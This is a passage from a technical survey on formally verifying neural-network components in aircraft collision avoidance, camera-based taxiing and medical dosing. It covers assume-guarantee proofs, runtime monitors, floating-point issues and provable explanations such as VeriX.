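Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer applied the idea to collision avoidance in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving facts about systems in which software makes decisions and physical objects then move according to differential equations. They start with a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are safe in each situation, and a proof that any controller that stays within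 the rule is safe indefinitely. They derive the network's specification from the envelope. Such specifications contain products of variables, because distances depend on speed multiplied by time. Ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they had to build their own solver.

They tested networks for the vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu, which outputs advice to climb or descend. In two scenarios they proved that the aircraft stay apart for unlimited time. In others the networks were unsafe, and the method mapped the regions of counterexamples, which are situations where the network's advice falls outside the envelope. Such advice need not lead to a collision, since an envelope can be stricter than necessary, but the safety proof no longer applies. A map of these regions is more useful to an engineer than a single failed test because it shows where to retrain or overrule the network.

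Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, point out a gap in that work. The network solver and the theorem prover were separate programs, and the researchers combined their results by hand. No program checked that both had used the same specification. If one had used feet for a distance and the other metres, the combined proof would be invalid.

### One specification for both proofs

Vehicle, the language Daggitt and colleagues extended in 2026, addresses this. An engineer writes the specification once, and Vehicle turns it into a training objective, queries for the Marabou verifier, and definitions for any of four theorem provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra).

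The first example is a car on a straight road with a crosswind. At each time step, the wind speed *w* changes by at most 1, and the car's sideways position changes by *v* + *w*, where *v* is its own sideways velocity. A sensor measures the position to within 0.25. The network receives the previous reading *s* and the latest reading *s′* and outputs a correction *c*, which the software adds to *v*. The specification is that *c* lies within 1.25 of *s* − 2*s′* when both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

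The core of the safety proof is a short calculation. Let *p* and *p′* be the previous and the latest position, so that *s* = *p* + *e* and *s′* = *p′* + *e′*, where *e* and *e′* are the sensor errors. The car's last move was *p′* − *p*. If the wind stays the same, its next move is that plus the correction, so its next position is

*p′* + (*p′* − *p*) + *c* = 2*p′* − *p* + (*p* + *e*) − 2(*p′* + *e′*) + *d* = *e* − 2*e′* + *d*,

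where *d*, the network's deviation from *s* − 2*s′*, is smaller than 1.25. The positions cancel. What remains is smaller than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2. A change in the wind adds at most 1, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre line, and the next reading stays within 3.25. The specification therefore applies again at the next step, and the argument can be repeated forever. Daggitt and colleagues carried out the full proof in all four provers.

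The other example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes five facts about a patient (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The system property is that the drug concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the patient receives. The network's specification requires the current concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose to stay below that limit. Connecting this specification to the system property took about 1,200 lines of Rocq, and Marabou proved that the trained network meets the specification.

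The result covers continuous time and an unlimited number of doses, but it rests on a simplified model that treats the body as a single container of blood. It also assumes that the device gives each dose only after the previous one has peaked. The specification guards only against overdose, so a network that always output zero would satisfy it while the infection went untreated. A certifier would also want a requirement for effectiveness.

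The theorem provers assume the network's property rather than checking it, so they would not catch an error in Vehicle or Marabou. In Agda and Rocq, Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, which prevents an engineer from verifying one network and installing another. Daggitt and colleagues consider the risk of a mismatch between Vehicle and the provers low because the language is small. They have not yet applied Vehicle to the established closed-loop benchmarks, which need non-linear specifications. The solvers that can handle such specifications do not yet support the standard file format.

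### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer runs it with limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for inputs on which a network misbehaves even though a verifier had declared it safe, and showed that rounding errors make such inputs possible.

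The usual solution is to prove the result with a margin larger than the rounding error. Suppose engineers show that the score for "strong left" is always at least 0.001 lower than the others, and that rounding can change any score by no more than 0.0001. The advisory will then be the same on the real computer. This works for ordinary networks, whose rounding errors are small, but it needs a separate bound on those errors for the hardware used. Some verifiers include rounding in their calculation. PyRAT's developers say that the results of their verifier, which came third in VNN-COMP, hold for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a conventional processor. The fastest verifiers, however, depend on graphics processors.

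The competition has had the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the organisers have run every counterexample on one fixed software version. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline results can still change with how they are computed. A certifier could avoid this problem for one aircraft by requiring the proof to cover the exact code and processor on board, but the developer would have to redo the proof whenever either changed.

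### Keeping the table as a fallback

Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed a hybrid that does not rely on the networks everywhere. The drone carries the small networks and the parts of the table that cover regions where the networks are unreliable. In those regions, the system uses the table's advisory. This addition is called the Safety Net.

ACAS Xu is well suited to the design because its table is a complete specification. Developers can use a verifier to check whether the network gives the table's advisory throughout the cell around each grid point. The system can then use the network in cells where the proof succeeds and the table in all others. At a tenth of a second per cell, checking one table's 90 million cells would take a single machine about 104 days, but the work is easy to divide among many machines.

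Such a hybrid gives a certifier a much simpler case than a network alone. The system relies on the network only where somebody has proved it correct, and the fallback and the switch are conventional software. The system is then as safe as the table, and the evidence for the table does not depend on machine learning. Werner and colleagues also say the hybrid saves memory while preserving correctness, but they point out that aviation has no certification process for systems based on machine learning.

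The fallback uses a lot of memory. Boniol and colleagues cite an estimate of at least 65 MB for a single table with the Safety Net, even with one input held fixed, compared with 0.5 MB for the networks alone. They propose dropping the network and storing each table as a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the input in which identical branches are merged. The five diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each and reproduce the table's advisory at every grid point. The generated program has about 1.5 million lines of C, and they tested it against every entry in the tables. On a small embedded computer it took 7 microseconds on average, compared with 514 for a network.

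For an encounter with one intruder, this leaves little reason to certify a learned component. However, the diagrams store only the winning advisory, not the costs of the others. With several intruders, ACAS Xu has to combine the costs for each of them before choosing an advisory, and Boniol and colleagues expect the diagrams to grow substantially if they include costs. The networks output a score for every advisory, but to use them with several intruders, developers would have to prove that the scores are accurate, because small errors for each intruder could together change which advisory has the lowest combined score.

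## A camera that keeps an aircraft on the taxiway centre line: dividing the proof

Engineers can check an ACAS Xu network against its table, but they have no such table for a network that processes camera images. TaxiNet, a simple experimental network from Boeing, takes a picture from a camera on an aircraft's right wing and estimates how many metres the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees its nose points away from the line. A conventional program, the controller, converts the two estimates into a steering command. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. Boeing does not intend to put TaxiNet into service, but outside researchers have used it to study how much they can prove about a closed loop that includes a camera.

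### Why nobody can write the specification

A verifier cannot use "the estimate is right for every possible image" as a specification. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), the input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. Nearly every combination of those numbers is visual noise that no camera would record, so the specification must define which images count. The right answer for an image also depends on where the aircraft stood when the camera took it, rather than on the pixels themselves. Nobody has a formula that describes, for each position, every image the camera could record there, in any light and weather and with any stain on the tarmac, as a usable specification would have to.

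Checking small changes to one photograph, as in the VGG-16 queries, does not help, because the next picture the camera takes on the taxiway will differ from every checked picture by more than those changes.

TaxiNet would fail such a specification anyway. On 11,108 images that Boeing supplied, its average error was about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. The effect of these errors depends on where the aircraft is and how the controller responds to them.

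### Splitting the system in two

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) divide the system where the network passes its estimates to the controller. M₁ is the controller and the moving aircraft, which engineers know how to model, and M₂ is the camera and the network. The safety property P is that the aircraft always stays within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

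Assume-guarantee reasoning connects the two sides through an assumption A about the estimates. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that whenever M is part of a system in which A holds, P holds as well. The rule is

⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩,

where ‖ means that the two parts run together and "true" means that nothing is assumed. If the controller and aircraft are safe whenever A holds, and the camera and network always satisfy A, then the whole system is safe. Daggitt and colleagues used the same pattern for the car in a crosswind, where a verifier could prove the network's half. Here that half includes a camera and the weather, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of it infeasible. What the division does provide is A itself, a statement of how good the estimates need to be.

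The coarsest model is small enough to work through by hand. It divides the taxiway into three strips. The middle strip reaches 2.7 metres to either side of the centre line, and the outer strips run from there to the 8-metre limit. The aircraft points left, straight or right, with "straight" covering about 12 degrees either way, so there are nine possible estimates of position and heading. The controller can go straight on, turn left or turn right, and it always steers towards the middle. One turn from a straight heading takes the aircraft into the next strip, still pointing that way. If it then goes straight on, it moves one more strip in that direction. Turning back straightens it without changing strip, and turning further the same way exceeds the 35-degree limit.

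| True situation | Safe commands | Estimates that lead to a safe command |
|---|---|---|
| Middle strip, pointing straight | Any | 9 of 9 |
| Middle strip, pointing to one side | Straight on, or turn back | 6 of 9 |
| Outer strip, pointing straight | Straight on, or turn towards the middle | 6 of 9 |
| Outer strip, pointing outwards | Turn back | 3 of 9 |

The table covers seven situations, counting left and right separately. In this model, an aircraft in an outer strip never points inwards. Let A be the statement that the estimate is always one listed in the last column. Every safe command leads from one of the seven situations to one of the seven, so an aircraft that starts in the middle and points straight ahead never leaves the taxiway. This proves ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ for any camera and any network.

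A allows some errors and rules out others of about the same size. Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand strip, pointing right. If the network places it in the middle strip, pointing right, the controller still turns left, as it should. If the network places it in the right-hand strip but pointing left, the controller goes straight on and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses such statements to help work out requirements for the network, which would otherwise have no written ones.

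### Searching a simulator for failures

Three years earlier, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) had measured how often TaxiNet fails, in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. The team, from the University of California and Boeing, used VerifAI, a toolkit that picks test conditions, runs each one in a simulator and records by how much the system met or missed its requirement. X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, rendered the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion. Each test specified the aircraft's starting position and heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. Boeing withheld the training images from the Berkeley researchers at first, so they did not know where the gaps in the training data were.

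Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, which was stricter than the 8-metre limit. Because the tests could start up to 8 metres from the line, the researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The system met this requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

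The researchers found likely causes in the recorded data. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It veered off about 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was harder to explain because the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon failures disappeared.

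They also repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the network had caused all the failures. This supports the controller's half of the assume-guarantee argument, but only for the runs they tried and only when the estimates are perfect.

Retraining on a wider range of simulated images raised the success rate to 82%, and a version trained on more evenly spread conditions reached 83%. A version with extra images from the start of the runway and the crossing reached 86% and left the runway in 0.5% of runs, although it did worse than the other two elsewhere on the runway. Continuing to train the 82% network with added images of the crossing lowered its success rate to 73%, which shows how unpredictable such repairs are. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical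 system.

This kind of search can find failures but cannot show that there are none. Its most useful result for a certifier is probably the list of causes, because each cause belongs in the operational design domain or in the next training set.

### Measured error rates in place of the camera

To get a probability of failure for the whole loop, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network in their model with measured error rates in *Closed-loop Analysis*. Of the 11,108 images, 7,035 showed the taxiway from an aircraft pointing straight ahead. TaxiNet classified 4,748 of these correctly, 2,139 as pointing left and 148 as pointing right. So in the model, whenever the aircraft points straight ahead, the estimate is "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. They did the same for the other headings and for the position.

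The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. The chain's size does not depend on the network's size. PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such chains, took less than a tenth of a second for a run of 30 steps.

With the error rates published for the three-strip model, the calculation for two steps fits on paper. An aircraft in the middle strip, pointing straight ahead, makes an unnecessary right turn with probability 0.294, mostly because the network so often reads "straight" as "left". It is then in the right-hand strip and points outwards, where only a left turn is safe. There the network reports the right-hand strip with probability 0.602 and the middle with 0.398, and it reports a heading of right, straight or left with 0.516, 0.377 and 0.107. The estimates that lead to a left turn have a total probability of

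0.602 × (0.516 + 0.377) + 0.398 × 0.516 = 0.743.

The remaining 0.257 is the chance of a violation, so the probability of a violation after two estimates is 0.294 × 0.257, or about 7.6%. An unnecessary left turn adds another 0.1%. The figure depends partly on the coarse model, in which one wrong turn carries the aircraft into the next strip, but it shows how an error rate in the network leads to an error rate in the vehicle.

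Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard, a set of rules extracted from the values of the network's internal neurons, to flag images on which TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% without the guard. The calculated probability of leaving the taxiway fell, and that of aborting was very small. However, the calculation treats each new image as independent of the last. If the guard rejects an image because of a shadow, the shadow will still be there a moment later, so rejections will cluster and the system will abort more often than calculated.

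The error rates are estimates from a limited number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals. The software could not go beyond four steps within two hours, and to get that far they left out errors that had never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never estimated that an aircraft on the far left was to the right of the centre line. But there were only 398 images from the far left, and by the 3/n rule from the first section, zero errors in 398 images is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%. Showing that the network violates A in at most one image in 10,000 would take about 30,000 images without a violation for each situation in the table. A certifier could use such a calculation to see which situations need more data, but the calculated probabilities are too high to support approval.

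### The assumption as a runtime monitor

A person can work out A by hand for nine estimates but not for hundreds. The other study by Păsăreanu and colleagues generates it automatically. The algorithm combines the model of the controller and aircraft with an error state that stands for any violation of P, then works backwards from that state to rule out every sequence of estimates that could lead there. The remaining sequences form the weakest assumption, which a camera and network satisfy exactly when the whole system is safe. Any stronger assumption would reject some networks that would keep the system safe.

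The algorithm can also produce a version that refers only to the estimates, not the aircraft's true position. This version can serve as a runtime monitor because it uses only information available to the aircraft. With three strips, the monitor has 7 states and the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 strips, the monitor has 301 states, the model has 92,709, and the algorithm takes 82 seconds. PRISM confirmed that the system with the monitor never violates P.

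The monitor can work without seeing the taxiway because it tracks the aircraft's position by dead reckoning. Its seven states match the seven situations in the table, and the model aircraft always responds to a command in the same way, so the starting position and the commands so far determine where the aircraft is. The monitor's guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the model of the aircraft's movement is. On a real taxiway, tyre slip and wind would make the monitor's record drift from the true position. Engineers could allow for this in the model, but the monitor would become stricter, and Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that an assumption about the estimates alone can turn out to be empty, meaning that no sequence of estimates is acceptable. Another position sensor would solve the problem where one is available, but if that sensor were good enough, the aircraft might not need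 the network.

The monitor also has to intervene often. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of the network breaking the assumption approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of TaxiNet. In the two-step example the monitor would intervene in nearly 8% of cases. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and hand over to the pilot, so an intervention causes a delay but can prevent an accident. The monitor has seven states, few enough for a certifier to examine it line by line, but an airline would not want a system that stops the aircraft this often.

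### When the light changes

The measured error rates apply to the images Boeing supplied. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of images must stay fixed and that the test images must be independent samples from it. Dusk changes that distribution, as does different paint at another airport, and the calculation cannot detect the change because it does not take images as input.

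Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show that the effect is large even within Boeing's own data. They sorted the images into bright and dark, and found that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. They then estimated separate error rates for each group and calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far within 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that it starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

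| Lighting during the 40 steps | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Error rates from all images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Pooling treats the light as if it changed at random from one picture to the next, so that good estimates soon correct for bad ones. In reality, a dark taxiway stays dark from picture to picture, so bad estimates come in succession.

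To cover changing conditions, Watson and colleagues divide a journey into stretches, each with one kind of lighting. Suppose engineers find a condition on the aircraft's likely positions such that, if it holds at the start of any stretch, it also holds at the end, and the stretch fails with probability at most ε. Then the probability of failure over *k* stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. If ε is 1%, the probability for ten stretches is at most 9.6%. Engineers don't need to know in advance when the light will change, but an expert still has to name the kinds of lighting and supply images for each. The shadow that Fremont's team found appears in bright pictures, so a division into bright and dark would have hidden it.

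### Models that generate the camera image

Error rates measured on a set of images don't cover images that nobody has taken. An alternative is to train a second network to replace the camera, generating an image from the aircraft's position and heading. Engineers can then join it to TaxiNet to form a single network with a handful of inputs. The 216,000 pixel values become an internal layer, so the verification methods used for ACAS Xu apply in principle.

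Katz, Corso and colleagues did this in 2022 with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that takes random numbers as input to vary its pictures. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that these random numbers weaken the proof. Because the numbers have no physical meaning, the verifier has to allow a wide range for them, and that range produces many pictures no camera would take. Their own generator has no random input, and they train it to concentrate on the parts of the picture that affect the controller's actions. On a simulated braking system and three simple control tasks, its bounds on how well the system meets its requirement were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But it produces only one image per position, so a proof based on it doesn't cover changes in lighting.

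Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, bring the variation back as physical quantities. Their generator takes a few of these, such as lighting, as extra inputs, each with a stated range that a certifier can read. A proof then covers every combination within those ranges. The conditions may change at every step, as with Watson's pooled rates, but here that does not weaken the proof, because it has to hold for the worst sequence of conditions, including constant darkness.

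For TaxiNet, Akinwande and colleagues tested only how closely their generator's images match simulated images it had not seen, and the match was closer than a GAN's. They ran their proofs on an emergency braking system. They count a starting condition as settled if the method either proves it safe or finds a collision, so the share settled does not measure how safe the brakes are. With an existing GAN in place of the camera, the method settled every starting condition, whereas the best earlier verifier had left 38% unsettled. With colour images and their own generator, it settled more than 80%.

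All these proofs concern the generator. In the assume-guarantee rule, they replace the claim that the camera and network satisfy A with a claim about the generator and network, which a verifier can prove. Someone must still show that the generator covers what the real camera will see. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the generator is faithful. They trained the generator on simulated pictures, so it covers a runway crossing or a patch of standing water only if someone included it in those pictures.

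### Foundation models as drafters

Researchers have recently proposed using foundation models for the parts of this work that depend on human imagination, such as listing conditions and drafting contracts. The fullest account is a research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026). They want a foundation model to propose specifications, tests and monitors, and conventional tools to check each proposal wherever someone can state precisely what counts as correct. They do not want to verify the foundation model itself or let it control a vehicle.

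Two systems already work along these lines for testing cars. TARGET uses a foundation model to translate traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the translation against that language, and generates driving scenarios from it. SAFE does something similar with accident reports, including sketches of the road, and reconstructs the crash in a simulator. Both keep a readable version between the model's output and the test, so an engineer can trace a test back to the rule or accident it came from.

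Zheng and colleagues want contracts for perception that state the conditions, such as lighting and sensor quality, under which a network's estimates are reliable. The guarantees can be probabilities or error bounds. When the conditions fail, the component should report "unknown" instead of a position. The controller then needs a safe response to "unknown", which engineers can design and verify by ordinary means. Detecting that the conditions have failed is much harder, because a network that misinterprets a dark image may also misjudge how dark it is.

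The agenda reports no trial of the whole approach on a working vehicle. A foundation model might well suggest that an aircraft's own shadow could confuse its camera, and a simulator could confirm it, as one did when Fremont's team switched the shadows off. But tools can check each suggestion, not whether the list is complete, and the camera's half of the proof depends on that list.

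## Explanations that come with a proof

Fremont's team traced TaxiNet's afternoon failures to the aircraft's shadow only after thousands of simulated runs. A tool that showed which parts of a picture a network relies on might let an engineer notice the shadow in the first few pictures, without having thought of it beforehand. The usual tools for this are weak evidence because their output does not determine what the network would do if the picture changed. Researchers have tried to replace them with explanations that a computer can prove. Some researchers prove which pixels are enough to settle a single decision, and others use an account of how a whole network works to prove how often it is right.

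### Why a heat map is weak evidence

Attribution methods score each input by its influence on an output. For an image, the scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. Many saliency methods use the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Suppose a network's confidence that there is an obstacle equals min(0.9, 2*r*) + 0.01*b*, where *r* is the strength of a radar echo and *b* is the brightness of the sky. At *r* = 0.8, a slight change in the echo has no effect, so the echo scores zero and the sky scores 0.01. Yet without the echo, the confidence would fall from about 0.9 to almost zero.

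Some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and found that some methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps mostly traced edges in the image, which look convincing because people also recognise objects by their edges.

Shapley values seem more principled. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players, and the popular tool SHAP uses them to divide a model's output among its inputs. An input's score is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. But even exact Shapley values can mislead. Imagine an infusion pump with two yes-or-no inputs. In fixed mode it gives 40 mg whether or not the patient has a fever. In adaptive mode it gives 50 mg with a fever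 and 10 mg without. A patient with a fever is on a pump in fixed mode, so the dose is 40 mg. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected doses are:

| What is known | Expected dose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 mg |
| Fixed mode | 40 mg |
| Fever | 45 mg |
| Fixed mode and fever | 40 mg |

Learning the mode first raises the expected dose by 5 mg, and learning it second lowers the dose by 5 mg, so the mode's average score is zero. Learning the fever first raises the expected dose by 10 mg, and learning it second changes nothing, so the fever scores 5. The input that determined the dose therefore ranks below one that had no effect on it.

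Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability Is Not a Game*, give small classifiers with the same fault. The SHAP scores there are exact, so better sampling would not help. A defender of SHAP can reply that it is meant to explain why this dose differs from the average dose, and a score for the fever is reasonable for that purpose. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, keep the Shapley formula but change what it averages. One option is to average the probability that the output stays the same. For the pump, that gives the mode a score of one half and the fever zero.

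In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result about methods that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline) and linear (the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores). SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. They showed that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, someone who uses such scores to infer how the model behaves near an input may do no better than random guessing. The pump shows why this can happen, since the fever's score comes entirely from adaptive mode, which this pump is not in. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model on changed inputs.

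### Inputs that are enough to settle a decision

A verifier like those used to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks can check all the changed inputs in a range at once, which makes a stricter kind of explanation possible. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees the same decision for any values of the other inputs within a stated range. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any input would break the guarantee. For the infusion pump, the mode alone is an abductive explanation, and the fever is not part of any.

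An obstacle alarm might have three inputs between 0 and 1: the radar echo *r*, the object's size in the camera image *c*, and its motion *m*. The alarm sounds if 3*r* + 2*c* + *m* is above 2.6. At one moment *r* = 0.9, *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.4, so the score is 4.1 and the alarm sounds. To find an explanation, we free the inputs one after another, letting each freed input move by up to 0.4, and calculate the lowest possible score each time.

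| Order | Inputs free to vary | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion first | *m* | 3.7 | *m* can stay free |
| | *m*, *c* | 2.9 | *c* can stay free |
| | *m*, *c*, *r* | 1.7 | *r* must be fixed |
| Radar first | *r* | 2.9 | *r* can stay free |
| | *r*, *c* | 2.1 | *c* must be fixed |
| | *r*, *m* | 2.5 | *m* must be fixed |

The first order gives the explanation {*r*} and the second gives {*c*, *m*}. Both are correct and minimal, but only the first has the fewest possible inputs. So an engineer could truthfully tell an assessor that the radar echo alone determined the decision, or that the camera size and the motion did. If the stated range let the free inputs take any value from 0 to 1, {*c*, *m*} would no longer be enough, because the radar echo could be 0.

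Every input that must be fixed also comes with a counterexample. In the first order, the counterexample is *r* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1, *m* = 0, which does not trigger the alarm. Researchers call such a case a counterfactual because it shows what would have changed the decision.

### VeriX, one pixel at a time

Early work on such explanations let the free inputs take any value and could handle only very simple models, such as a network with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units that told two handwritten digits apart. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, restricted the free inputs to small changes and applied the idea to image networks. A set of pixels A explains the output for a picture *x* if, for every picture *x′* that equals *x* on A and differs from it by at most ε in each other pixel,

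|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ δ.

In VeriX, δ is zero for a classifier, so the label must stay the same. For a network that outputs a number, δ is the deviation the user will tolerate.

1. It ranks the pixels by how much the network's confidence changes when it blacks out or inverts each one, and starts with the least sensitive.
2. It asks a verifier, Marabou, whether the output can change if this pixel and all the pixels already declared irrelevant vary by up to ε.
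3. If Marabou proves that it cannot, the pixel joins the irrelevant set.
4. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the pixel joins the explanation, and VeriX keeps any counterexample as a counterfactual.

VeriX needs only one pass through the picture. Time limits can make its explanation larger than necessary, but not wrong, because VeriX declares a pixel irrelevant only after proving it.

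Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and on the ten most common classes of GTSRB (German traffic signs, 32 by 32 pixels). The networks were tiny. The digit network had two hidden layers of ten units and was 92% accurate, and the sign network was convolutional and 94% accurate. A digit's explanation contained 181 of the 784 pixels on average and took 175 seconds to compute, with ε at 5% of the brightness range. A sign's explanation contained 357 of the 1,024 pixels and took 14 minutes, with ε at only 0.5%. When VeriX went through the pixels in random order, the explanations for digits grew to 294 pixels.

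VeriX's explanations included pixels that a person would not expect. For a handwritten "2", it marked parts of the black background as well as the white stroke, because white pixels on the left could have turned the digit into a "0". A saliency map that highlights only the stroke would miss that the network also depends on where the stroke is absent. For signs with dark symbols on white, such as "road work", the essential pixels were mostly in the white area.

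The paper also compares VeriX with Anchors, a well-known tool that picks out whole segments of an image and offers no proof. The researchers pasted other images into the parts that Anchors had treated as irrelevant. After 1,000 such changes per image, only 37 of 100 Anchors explanations for digits still held, and only 15 of 100 for signs. The paper lists VeriX at 100%, but that figure refers to changes of at most ε, which are far smaller than a pasted background. The test shows that Anchors explanations break easily, but not that VeriX explanations would have survived the same changes.

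Wu and colleagues then trained their own small TaxiNet for aircraft taxiing, on pictures cropped and reduced to 27 by 54 grey pixels. It estimates the distance to the centre line with an average error of 0.82 metres. VeriX marked the centre line, a more distant line, and the bottom middle of the picture, which the network apparently uses to detect whether the centre line is there. This is reassuring, since an engineer would want the network to use those regions.

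The paper also concludes that modest changes, such as different brightness due to weather, will not compromise taxiing. The proof does not support this, because it holds the explanation's pixels exactly fixed, while a change in the weather alters every pixel. It allows the other pixels to change by at most ε, which was 5% here, and the aircraft's shadow darkens a patch of tarmac by much more than that.

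There is also no natural value for ε. In one example, changing every pixel by up to 1% could not alter the network's label for a "0", so the explanation at that setting was empty. Explanations shrink as a network becomes more robust, and a perfectly robust network gets none. The user has to raise ε until the explanation is no longer empty, and it then describes changes larger than those the network can withstand.

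### Faster search and larger networks

VeriX calls the verifier once per pixel. On a network with only two small convolutional layers and one hidden layer, it took 83 minutes for a digit, 2.4 hours for a taxiway picture and 3.6 hours for a traffic sign. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which frees pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that half the picture can vary together, no pixel in that half needs a separate check. Otherwise, VeriX+ splits the half again. It also ranks the pixels by how far the network's confidence can fall when each one varies by ε. These changes cut computing time by up to 90% on digits and explanation size by up to 38% on signs.

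*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) introduces FaVeX, which saves more by reusing work. Consecutive queries differ by only one or a few pixels, so FaVeX starts each query from the case splits that settled the last one. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the image that came closest to changing the label last time and alters only the new pixels. It also stops checking pixels in batches once it has to check single pixels, since large irrelevant batches are then unlikely. The table compares the three search methods with the same verifier on networks with two hidden layers, averaged over 100 images. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

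| Hidden units | Images | ε | Pixels in explanation | One by one | Batches | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Digits | 0.1 | 71 of 784 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 20 | Signs | 0.05 | 352 of 1,024 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| 100 | Digits | 0.2 | 83 of 784 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 100 | Signs | 0.1 | 287 of 1,024 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 204 of 1,024 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

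These networks are far too small for a real camera. De Palma and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, whose developers had trained it to be easy to verify. With the usual definition and a limit of 60 seconds per query, computing an explanation took four hours for a digit and seven hours for a photograph. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel in the explanations was included because the verifier ran out of time.

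They therefore changed the definition to label a pixel "unknown" when the verifier cannot decide about it, and to let that pixel vary in later queries instead of fixing it. That gives the search more freedom, so it finds counterexamples more easily. The resulting explanation separates the unknown pixels from those that demonstrably matter in combination with the others. Averaged over three digits, 207 pixels demonstrably mattered and 249 were unknown, and each explanation took 74 minutes. For three photographs, the averages were 467 and 266 pixels, in 1.8 hours. The proof that the remaining pixels are irrelevant is as strong as before, but an explanation that covers 58% of a digit or 72% of a photograph is hard for a person to read.

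### Asking about one dangerous mistake

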